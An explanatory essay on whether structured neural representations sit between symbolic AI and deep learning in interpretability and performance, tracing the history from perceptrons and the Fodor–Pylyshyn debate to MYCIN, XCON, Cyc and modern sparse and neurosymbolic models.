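# Whether structured neural representations fall between symbolic AI and deep learning in interpretability and performance

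## What would it mean to fall between symbolic AI and deep learning?

In symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), people give a computer knowledge by writing it as symbols and rules, while in deep learning an artificial neural network learns it from examples and stores it as numbers. Structured neural representations are also learned from examples, but their designers build them so that identifiable parts stand for roles, objects, concepts or rules.

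Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies, gives the usual account, in which early symbolic systems let people trace a chain of inferences but proved brittle in noisy settings, while deep networks are far more accurate and far harder to understand. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has charted much the same trade-off. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used "structured neural representations" for a category that differs from both. One could easily then picture a line with rules at one end, ordinary networks at the other and structured representations somewhere along it. Experiments can test this arrangement only once its terms are defined.

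### The two ends of the line

A symbol is a discrete mark that stands for something, such as a word, a letter in a formula or a variable name in a program. A rule allows a step from some symbols to others, such as "if x chases y, then y is in danger." A knowledge base stores facts and rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them to each case. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, worked this way and could show which rules had led to a diagnosis.

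A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by the weight (the strength) of the connection that delivered it, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after some adjustment. The activity of a whole layer at one moment is a list of numbers, or vector. Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Most leading systems now use a network design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. A large language model is a very large network, nearly always a transformer, that has learned from vast amounts of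 text to predict what comes next.

Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden units, the neurons in a network's middle layers. The entry *Connectionism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk came to represent vowels and consonants as two different patterns of activity across all its hidden units, with no single unit for either. Such patterns are called distributed representations, and they are a large part of what people mean when they call networks opaque.

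### One sentence, three representations

The sentence "cats chase dogs" shows the contrast. In logic, it can be written without quantifiers as chase(cats, dogs). Anyone who knows the notation can read this formula and tell from the order of the names which animals do the chasing.

An ordinary network represents the same sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows a sentence vector that begins 0.15, 0.30, −0.02 and continues for several lines. No entry is labelled "subject" or "dog". If the network can answer questions about who chased whom, the vector must contain that information, but a person will not find it by looking at the numbers.

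The third form is a set of pairs: subject–cats, verb–chase, object–dogs. In each pair, the position is the role and the item that occupies it is the filler. Joining the two is called binding, and a network needs some way to do it. If the code for a sentence were the sum of the codes for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same code, because addition ignores order. Tensor products, one way to encode role–filler pairs in a vector, give the two sentences different codes.

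The result is still a list of numbers, and it may be no easier to read than the ordinary network's list. McCoy and colleagues point out that stretching and rotating the vector space hides the pattern from people but leaves it intact for a network. A person can read the representation only if they know the vectors for the roles, which let them recover each filler with a simple calculation.

### The families in the middle

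Several quite different designs fall under the heading of structured neural representation:

- Role–filler vectors hold a whole structure in one vector, from which a known procedure can recover what occupies each position.
- Concept bottlenecks make a network score its input on concepts that people have named before it gives an answer.
- Sparse networks have zeros for most of their weights, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.
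- Object slots and graph networks give each object its own vector, and graph networks also draw explicit links between the objects.
- Networks joined to rules, or neurosymbolic systems, combine a neural network with logic, a program or a solver.

Researchers disagree about what belongs in this last family. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in a survey of work from 2020 to mid-2026, count a system as neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take part directly in learning or inference. They treat looser tool use as a neighbouring area. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes language models that write Python code and send it to an interpreter. By that definition, much of today's commercial AI already falls between symbolic AI and deep learning.

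Many systems of this kind also don't use a strictly intermediate representation. *Bridging the Gap* (Zhang and Sheng, 2024) sorted 191 neurosymbolic studies by whether their representation could support network vectors and symbolic logic at the same time. Only three could, and the other 188 worked in one form or the other. This suggests that the typical hybrid joins a neural part to a symbolic part, with a translation step between them. One part may then be much more readable than the other.

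### What a person might understand

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, but this description does not specify what counts as understanding. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that researchers were using the word for several distinct properties, often without defining them, and that a claim about interpretability means little until its author says which one they mean.

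The most demanding property is simulatability, Lipton's term for whether a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Size matters more for simulatability than the kind of model. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable. A tree may also have far too many branches to take in as a whole, even when the path from root to leaf for any one case is short enough to follow.

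A person may instead be able to understand each part of a model without holding the whole in mind. Lipton calls this decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Sparse networks offer something similar on a small scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and traced how one of them closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention component carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The full explanation involves 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers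 Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models.

Names can mislead, however, because a weight's meaning can change while its label stays the same. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

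Interpretability can also mean being able to predict what an edit will do. This is closer to what an engineer wants, and it does not require a full explanation of the rest of the system. McCoy and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and altered its internal vector so that "clever" moved from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The model then behaved as though it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Much of the hope in Drexler's essay rests on this property: if separate facts have separate, readable representations, people could correct an AI system's knowledge roughly as they edit a set of statements.

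Lipton also discusses two properties that matter less to the claim. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution for linear models, but not for deep networks. Post-hoc explanations are produced after the fact, such as a written justification or a heat map over an image. They may be useful but need not describe how the system reached its answer, and an explanation tuned to satisfy people can be plausible but false.

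These properties do not always rank models in the same order. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to come near a deep network's accuracy. Their training procedure is still well understood, but those inputs may have no obvious meaning to a reader, whereas the deep network works on nearly raw data. There is also little direct evidence about readers. Stan and colleagues found human subjects in few of the 273 studies they reviewed, so researchers often use substitutes. Gao and colleagues, for example, count the connections in the smallest circuit that can do a task, and say that circuit size is only a proxy.

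### Performance at equal cost

Performance is how well a system does a stated task, and it is hard to compare fairly when systems are built with different resources. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements in general-purpose AI came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power during initial training. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a small structured network from a university laboratory loses to a commercial language model, the difference in budget could account for the whole result. A comparison can also unfairly favor the structured network, because a sparse network may match a dense one on a test after using much more computation. Gao and colleagues call their own sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy".

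The amount of data can even reverse the ranking of two methods. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) describes an image classifier with a symbolic version and a neural version, and a method for translating one into the other. The symbolic version learns what typical members of each category look like, while the neural version learns the boundaries between categories. Ng and Jordan had earlier found that methods of the first type reach their best performance with less data, but that the second type tends to perform better when data are plentiful. The symbolic version could therefore be ahead on a small dataset and behind on a large one.

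Computational efficiency is ambiguous in the same way, because the ranking depends on whether one counts operations or hours. When the symbolic version learns from an image, it updates only the nodes along a single path through its tree, whereas the neural version computes at every node. But the neural version can use graphics processors, and it finishes training sooner on larger images.

### The claim and how it could fail

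With one sense of interpretability fixed, and one task at one budget of data and computation, the claim comes down to two inequalities:

Interpretability: symbolic > structured > ordinary deep network

Performance: symbolic < structured < ordinary deep network

Both conditions must hold for the same system in the same setting. A design does not meet them if it is readable on a toy problem but performs well only in a larger version that nobody can read.

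The claim could be wrong because structured systems do better than it allows. A system as readable as rules and as strong as the best network would not be a compromise, and much of the enthusiasm for hybrids comes from the hope of building one. Drexler (2021) leans this way on performance. *Language for Intelligent Machines* proposes that machines store knowledge in learned graphs of vectors, a medium it calls "more expressive and computationally tractable than natural language". The review *QNR Prospects* takes him to be promising systems more powerful than either tradition can produce alone. He is more modest about readability. He expects such graphs to be easier to interpret than opaque networks, but concedes that in the worst plausible case people could tell what an expression was about while its content stayed "substantially opaque". If he is right about both, structured representations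 fall between the two traditions only in interpretability.

Structured neural representations could also do worse on both performance and interpretability. A built-in constraint might reduce accuracy so much that a hand-written program does the job better, while the labelled parts turn out not to represent what their labels describe. A commenter on Drexler's essay explained how interpretability could fail. If a learning system must store its knowledge in simple graphs of understandable pieces, yet still does everything an unconstrained system can, the commenter wrote, the obvious inference is that the complicated computation has moved into the unconstrained parts. Drexler replied that designers influence where knowledge ends up, because they decide how to distribute computation, information and storage capacity, and can give each agent enough for its task but not orders of magnitude more.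 Who is right depends on whether designers can limit the capacity of the unlabelled parts without losing the performance that made the network worth having.

A system may also fall in between on performance alone. It would be more accurate than rules but less accurate than an ordinary network, and no easier to interpret than the network. This would be the worst of the mixed cases, because the designer would give up accuracy without gaining interpretability.

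Finally, there may be no single scale on which a system can fall between symbolic AI and deep learning. Chiatti and colleagues use four scales (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning), and a system's place on one does not determine its place on the others. In their description of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, a user can supply new lemmas and the proof-checking language Lean guarantees that finished proofs are correct, but the system cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma.

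Deep learning may also be wrongly placed at the unstructured end of the line. McCoy and colleagues report that role–filler structures closely approximate the internal vectors of seven ordinary language models, none of which had such structure built in. To the extent that this holds, "unstructured" is a poor description of deep learning, and a comparison has to establish what a designed structure adds to one that training already produces.

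## Where did the contrast between readable symbols and opaque networks come from?

The contrast grew out of a dispute between symbolic AI researchers and neural network researchers over how to build an intelligent machine. For decades they argued mainly about what each kind of machine could do and which kind resembled a mind. Readability was a side issue until neural networks began to outperform symbolic systems.

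### Perceptrons and programs

Neural networks are older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traces them to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a model neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added a way for such a network to learn. His Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images, had 400 photoelectric cells, and electric motors adjusted the dials that held its weights. The US Navy paid for much of the work.

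John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for a different programme. McCarthy later wrote that he had wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting machines to which the early networks belonged. Also in 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. The designers of such programs chose the symbols, wrote the rules for changing them and often invented the world the symbols described, such as a board game or a few simple objects in a room. People could follow the reasoning because the designers had written every part of it. The programs did well in these closed worlds but badly outside them.

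According to Cardon and colleagues, a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also received 75% of the AI research funding from the Air Force and ARPA (later renamed DARPA) between 1964 and 1974. In the 1980s, symbolic researchers turned to expert systems, which replaced the invented worlds with rules collected from specialists. MYCIN had about 600 rules, and the Cyc project set out to write down common sense.

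### The perceptron controversy

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple networks can compute. The result that people remember concerns "exclusive or", the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and answers yes when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. To get every case right, it must satisfy four conditions:

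- Neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, answer yes: w₁ > t
- Only the second on, answer yes: w₂ > t
- Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

If each weight is greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so the sum is also greater than t. This violates the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding a layer of hidden units solves the problem. One hidden unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are on, and the output unit turns on only when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. In 1969, however, researchers lacked a good general method for training hidden units.

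Many readers nevertheless concluded that neural networks as a whole had no future. For his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) interviewed about forty people, including Minsky, Papert and several network pioneers. He found that the book's arguments applied only to single-layer perceptrons and that its remarks on networks with more layers were its weakest part. Network researchers pointed this out at the time without success. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributed the official verdict to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funds and lines of authority. Symbolic researchers also benefited from working on digital computers, which were rapidly becoming faster and cheaper, while the early network machines stored their weights as analogue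 quantities.

Minsky and Papert changed their account of *Perceptrons* as neural networks came back into fashion. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, and that the book had put a stop to them. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI, jealous of the research money going to her sister, neural networks, sends two huntsmen to kill her. He admitted to some hostility in the work, but he also wrote that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do, and that AI researchers had taken it as proof that all neural networks were bad.

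Olazaran assumes that people can always read scientific evidence in more than one way, so his method makes a social explanation likely from the start. His narrower finding, that people drew a conclusion about every kind of network from proofs that covered only one kind, doesn't depend on that assumption.

The official history also exaggerates how much research on networks declined afterwards. Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg, Shun-ichi Amari and others kept working on them through the 1970s, though mostly in neuroscience and psychology. Cardon and colleagues repeat the common account that a "first AI winter" stalled both programmes in that decade. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh checked this account against the membership of the main American special interest group for AI, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when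 the field was supposedly at its lowest. Membership measures general interest, though, and Haigh allows that the leading laboratories may still have lost funding.

### The return of networks in 1986

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a method for training hidden units. It starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. Paul Werbos had developed a similar algorithm in the 1970s but, Olazaran reports, met considerable resistance to using it on neural networks. The 1986 method had support from a group of researchers, money from the Office of Naval Research and a two-volume manifesto, *Parallel Distributed Processing*.

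In one experiment in the manifesto, a network learned the exclusive-or function after 2,232 rounds of training. Papert asked whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

Hidden units made networks more powerful but harder to read, because nobody assigns the units a meaning. Critics soon accused network researchers of not understanding their own systems. Symbolic AI could not benefit from this criticism, because the market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards.

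### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the most influential objection to the new networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that connectionism, the neural-network approach to the mind, could not account for a basic property of thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. Their objection was unrelated to whether people could read the networks.

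A symbolic theory explains it easily. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols, joined by the same rule, so a mind that can build one can build the other. A network, by contrast, might have a separate unit for each thought, and it could have one unit without the other.

*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by building a symbol system out of neurons, it only describes the hardware on which the symbols run and is no longer an alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the usual arguments for connectionism made sense only as arguments about hardware.

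The hardware reading seriously challenges the idea of a middle position. A network that exactly implements a symbolic program gives the same answers as the program, so it can be faster or more resistant to damage but no more accurate. A structured network can be more accurate than the program only if it also does something that the program's rules do not describe.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that single units in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and that a concept is a pattern across many units. In his account, the network settles into a state that satisfies as many soft constraints as it can. These are numerical preferences such as "these two features usually occur together". At a coarse level, the result may look like strict rule-following, and a symbolic description will then be roughly correct. But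 the behaviour will sometimes depart from the rules, because no part of the network applies them.

Smolensky described this level of analysis as "intermediate between those of symbolic cognitive models and neural models". This is an early claim that something lies in between, but he was placing a theory between conscious concepts and brain cells. He did not say that such networks would be moderately readable or moderately accurate. He thought it "far from clear" that they had enough computational power for high-level tasks, and he found them difficult to analyse.

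He also explained what readable knowledge is for. Scientists and lawmakers put knowledge into sentences so that many people can access it, check one another's conclusions and apply it with little experience. These needs arise when people share knowledge, and an expert's private skill may work well without meeting any of them.

The two sides never agreed on whether Smolensky had escaped the dilemma. He went on to develop vectors that encode the tree structures of symbolic theories, but Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, insisted that the solution still did not work. Much of the argument was about whether the parts encoded in a vector can have effects. In a written formula, the symbol "cats" is physically present and can affect what happens next, whereas in a vector it can only be recovered by calculation. In the language-model experiment by McCoy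 and colleagues, moving an adjective within a vector changed the model's answers, which is evidence that encoded parts can have effects of their own.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, made the simpler objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed connectionists reject structured representations, when connectionists had already tried many times to build them. If so, structure could not be what divided the two camps.

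### Two proposals for a middle

Minsky built a neural network machine as a student in 1951, co-wrote the book that discredited perceptrons in 1969, and in 1991 published an essay in *AI Magazine* that called for combining symbolic and neural approaches. He argued that purely numerical networks were bad at reasoning, and that purely logical systems were bad at representing uncertain, approximate and analogical links between things. A capable machine would need many kinds of parts, with some managing others. He also objected to opacity on engineering grounds, because the other parts of a system cannot use what a network has learned when it is stored in numerical weights. On this view, opacity limits performance, and making a network more readable could make the whole system stronger.

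In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric level of representation between symbols and neurons. Colours, for example, occupy a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Each shade is a point, the distance between two points shows how different the shades are, and the word "red" names a region. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions, so if two shades are red, every shade on the straight line between them is also red. One way to get such regions is to choose a typical example of each colour and assign every shade to the nearest example.

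This geometry keeps the degrees of similarity that a plain symbol loses, and a person can still say what a point means because the axes are named. A trained network may contain the same arrangement of colours in directions that nobody has labelled, which a reader would have to find before they could interpret any point.

### How the trade-off became a chart

Before their opacity became a public concern, neural networks had to displace another rival, support vector machines, which many machine-learning researchers preferred from the 1990s. Support vector machines separate categories using a method that is guaranteed to find the best solution, whereas back-propagation may settle on weights that are only better than similar ones. Cardon and colleagues describe how Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio persuaded other researchers to accept less intelligible models and weaker guarantees in return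 for better results on large, messy datasets.

The decisive demonstration came in 2012, at a contest to label photographs. A computer vision researcher recalled to Cardon and colleagues that the leading teams had error rates of about 27%, while a deep network from Hinton's group reached 17%. The defeated teams were vision specialists, not symbolic AI researchers. They designed the features a program should look for by hand, and believed that people should be able to explain every step.

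In 2016 DARPA announced a research programme on explainable AI, and its documents included a chart with performance on one axis and explainability on the other. The chart placed deep learning highest in performance and lowest in explainability, decision trees at the opposite corner, and random forests, support vector machines and graphical models such as Bayesian networks in between. The axes had no units, and the chart referred to no task, dataset or measurement, so it illustrated the problem DARPA wanted to fund research on but gave no evidence that performance and explainability trade off in this way. When the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reprinted the chart in 2019, she labelled it a fictional depiction.

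Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues redrew the chart in a widely cited 2020 survey of explainable AI. They added more methods, including linear regression and rule-based learning, and put rule-based learning at the interpretable end. They also marked an area where new techniques might make accurate models easier to understand or interpretable models more accurate. They warned that a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the input features are good. Their chart was also a sketch with no measured points.

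Both charts compare methods that learn from data, including "rule-based learning", where the rules themselves are learned. Neither includes the expert systems and logic programs of classical symbolic AI, so using the charts to support a ranking of symbolic AI, structured representations and deep learning extends them to systems they don't cover.

### The promise of improving both

*Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the 2020 survey, had already argued that the trade-off could be overcome. It starts from the usual ranking of symbolic and connectionist methods but predicts that combining them "will put aside the trade-off" by improving both sides of it. One reason it gives is that if developers can see that a model relies on a bias in its training data, they can correct it.

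Their example is a program that writes captions for photographs. If its training photos often show old people on park benches, it may call anyone on a bench a senior. The proposed system extracts a list of words that the network tends to confuse, such as "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior", and groups them under "person". Training then adds two penalties. The first applies when the person is masked out of the photo, and it disappears only if the network gives every word in the group the same probability. The second applies when the person is visible, and it pushes the network to favour one word. A reasoning component then reports that the system recognised a person and whether it could identify which kind.

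From that report, a user would learn how certain the system is, but not what in the photograph made it choose "man". Bennetot and colleagues left the evaluation to future work, so their paper contains a design and a prediction but no results.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, made the larger historical claim that such combinations are the "third wave" of AI. They hoped to join the robust learning of neural networks to the reasoning and explainability of symbolic representations. The label suggests an orderly sequence in which symbols come first, networks second and the combination last. Yet the same paper draws on 20 years of research into combining them, which means that the third wave was under way well before deep learning's victory in 2012.

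### Were there only two camps?

Publication records give the two-camp story some support. Cardon and colleagues collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and mapped which of the 100 most-cited authors tend to appear together in reference lists. An algorithm that looks for closely linked groups found a symbolic group around McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon and a connectionist group around Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton, though it was not given these categories in advance.

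One citation study used keywords to collect 65,522 symbolic publications and 106,278 connectionist ones, then compared how often other work cited each set. Connectionist work led in the early cybernetic period, symbolic work from the 1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s. The study counted a paper as symbolic if it used terms such as "expert system" or "Prolog" and as connectionist if it used terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning", so it could not have shown a third tradition.

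The graph is also an imperfect guide to which side was in favour. It shows connectionism ahead from the mid-1990s, but the pioneers of deep learning remember 1995 to 2007 as their worst years, when conferences refused their papers and few institutions would support them. One likely reason is that the keywords also match papers by engineers who used neural networks as a tool and took no part in the dispute.

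Other approaches existed throughout. According to Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark listed symbolic AI, connectionism and artificial life as the three main approaches to AI. Symbolic researchers had also made their logic less strict by attaching probabilities to rules. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb object that Hinton uses "symbolic AI" to mean expert systems that cannot learn, although symbolic machine learning has a long tradition. They consider "neurons versus symbols" too vague to organise the debate. They prefer to distinguish localist representations, which have an identifier for each concept, from representations distributed across a vector; neural networks can use either.

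The institutional rivalry was real, but much of the neat contrast between the two approaches came later. Whichever side was ahead had reasons to describe the other as a single failed idea, as the fate of *Perceptrons* shows. Hinton similarly said in 2017 that people who took thoughts to be symbolic expressions "just made a huge mistake".

The citation map also shows that readability did not separate the groups. The critics Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle are on the symbolic side because people who write about symbolic AI cite them. Vladimir Vapnik, whose support vector machines pushed neural networks out of fashion, is on the connectionist side. So is Leo Breiman, a pioneer of decision trees, which DARPA's chart placed at the readable end.

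## Are symbolic systems as readable as their reputation?

DARPA's chart left out expert systems, but people put symbolic AI at the readable end of the scale in large part because these systems can show the reasoning behind their conclusions. MYCIN is a good test of that reputation because its designers wrote every rule by hand and intended users to query the program about its rules.

### How MYCIN explained an answer

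MYCIN advised doctors on patients with serious infections. It reasoned backwards, so to identify the organism responsible, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about organisms. It then treated each condition in those rules as a new question, to be settled with other rules or by asking the doctor. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply.

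Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient named J. Smith. MYCIN had asked whether Smith was a "compromised host", meaning a person with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times and got three rules, which in shortened form read:

- Rule 343: If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is not immunosuppressed.
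- Rule 395: If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: If the patient has bacterial meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the organism may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas.

The numbers are certainty factors, which set how strongly a rule supports each conclusion. The doctor answered no, so MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids and that rule 543 did not apply. After the consultation, the doctor could ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids, and the program would trace the decision back through rule 395 to that answer.

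These explanations list the rules that the program actually used, so they avoid the main weakness of explanations made up after the fact. A doctor who disagrees with a conclusion can find the rule behind it. This is an advantage over a network's list of weights, and it holds despite the criticisms below.

### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he tried to teach with them. He built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, assuming that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners. But students needed three kinds of knowledge that the rules did not contain.

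MYCIN did not contain the reasons for its rules. One rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nothing in the program referred to bones or teeth. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can judge when to break it. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, stained teeth are an acceptable harm. MYCIN could print the rule but could not work out that exception.

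The programmers were only partly to blame. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly that they clearly did not normally go through the steps they described. Experts drop the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from one patient to the next. A rule base copied from experts therefore leaves out some of the reasoning behind its rules.

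MYCIN's strategy was also hidden, mostly in the order of its rules and their conditions. One rule requires, among other things, that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them as written, so putting age first kept it from asking whether a small child drank. The rule's author knew why age came first, but the program treated the age condition like any other. The order of the rules was worse because it had no rationale. MYCIN tried them by number, so it often asked one question before another only because somebody had entered one rule earlier.

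The rules also left out how their terms were related. They connected a low white blood cell count to E. coli, but the knowledge base didn't include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. Clancey also found that the certainty factors generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment, though a reader would probably take a value like 0.4 for a probability.

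MYCIN still performed well on ordinary cases. Clancey thought the missing knowledge would matter in unusual ones, such as when a fungal meningitis normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism there. A doctor can make sense of such a case by understanding how the disease spreads, but that knowledge is missing from a program that only links the disease to travel.

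Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately from the medical facts. They spent many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, working out what the rules were for. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (1993), he observed that if designers replace a rough instruction with the exact conditions for following it, the program needs more data and more reasoning, and may fail to apply the instruction in some situations where it would help. This is a trade-off between readability and performance within a purely symbolic system.

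By then he had also changed his mind about what makes a system transparent. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He wrote that a "glass box" is a relation between a design and the practices of a community. The same rule may be clear to a specialist in infectious diseases but meaningless to the programmer who has to maintain it.

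### Thousands of rules, then millions

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, a rule-based system, to configure computer systems. According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year. Its performance was satisfactory, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

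Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the most serious drawback of XCON's rules. Some of it was unrelated to readability, because DEC's products kept changing and any system would have needed updates. But XCON also became harder to correct as it grew, even though each rule kept the same legible form and symbolic systems are supposed to be easy to correct. Clancey's work on MYCIN suggests one reason. To change a rule safely, a person needs to know why its conditions are there and which other rules depend on it, and neither is written in the rule.

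Cyc was a much larger attempt. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers the common sense that encyclopedias leave out. Lenat (1995) gives examples of its contents: people must be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Each example is easy to read, and Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertises an AI that "explains itself transparently".

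Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, after some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. A person who read one assertion every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about forty working years to read them all. By 2010 Cyc had divided its assertions among more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels deep in a hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to decide where a new fact belonged.

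In Cyc, legibility also conflicted with speed. People wrote its knowledge in a logical language designed for them, but most of its inference engines, which eventually numbered more than 1,100, could not work on that language efficiently. The system therefore translated each statement into lower-level forms that suited particular engines but were very hard for people to write, and it did most of its reasoning on those forms.

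Statements that seem sensible individually can also lead to false conclusions when combined. Liu repeats a story about a researcher who represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". Under another rule in the same system, anyone who fell into a river, could not swim and had no friends nearby would drown. Gravity has no arms, legs or friends, so the program concluded that gravity had drowned. Both rules are easy to read, and someone checking them separately would probably have approved them.

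Even in a system as large as Cyc, the explanation for one answer may still have been short enough to follow. But nobody could read the knowledge base and predict its answers in general. It is also unclear how much all this work improved performance, because Cyc never produced results on public benchmarks.

### If the names were taken away

The gravity story is funny because readers know what gravity is, while the program had only the word. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned that his fellow AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then easily believed that those parts understood things or had goals. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". With a neutral name like G0034, the example in Envisioning's *wishful mnemonics* (2026), the researcher would have to show what the part does.

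John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned this warning into an argument about the whole ranking. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a small causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. This looks very easy to interpret. Wentworth's test is to replace every label with a meaningless string. With letters, the diagram becomes:

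A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, D → E

and the probability of any combination of values is

P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A) × P(D | B, C) × P(E | D)

where P(B | A) means the probability of B given A. The calculations come out exactly as before, because the mathematics never used the labels. But nobody could tell that the diagram is about a pavement. Wentworth points out that it would fit his sleep equally well: the season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both of these affect how well he sleeps, and sleep affects how productive he is the next day.

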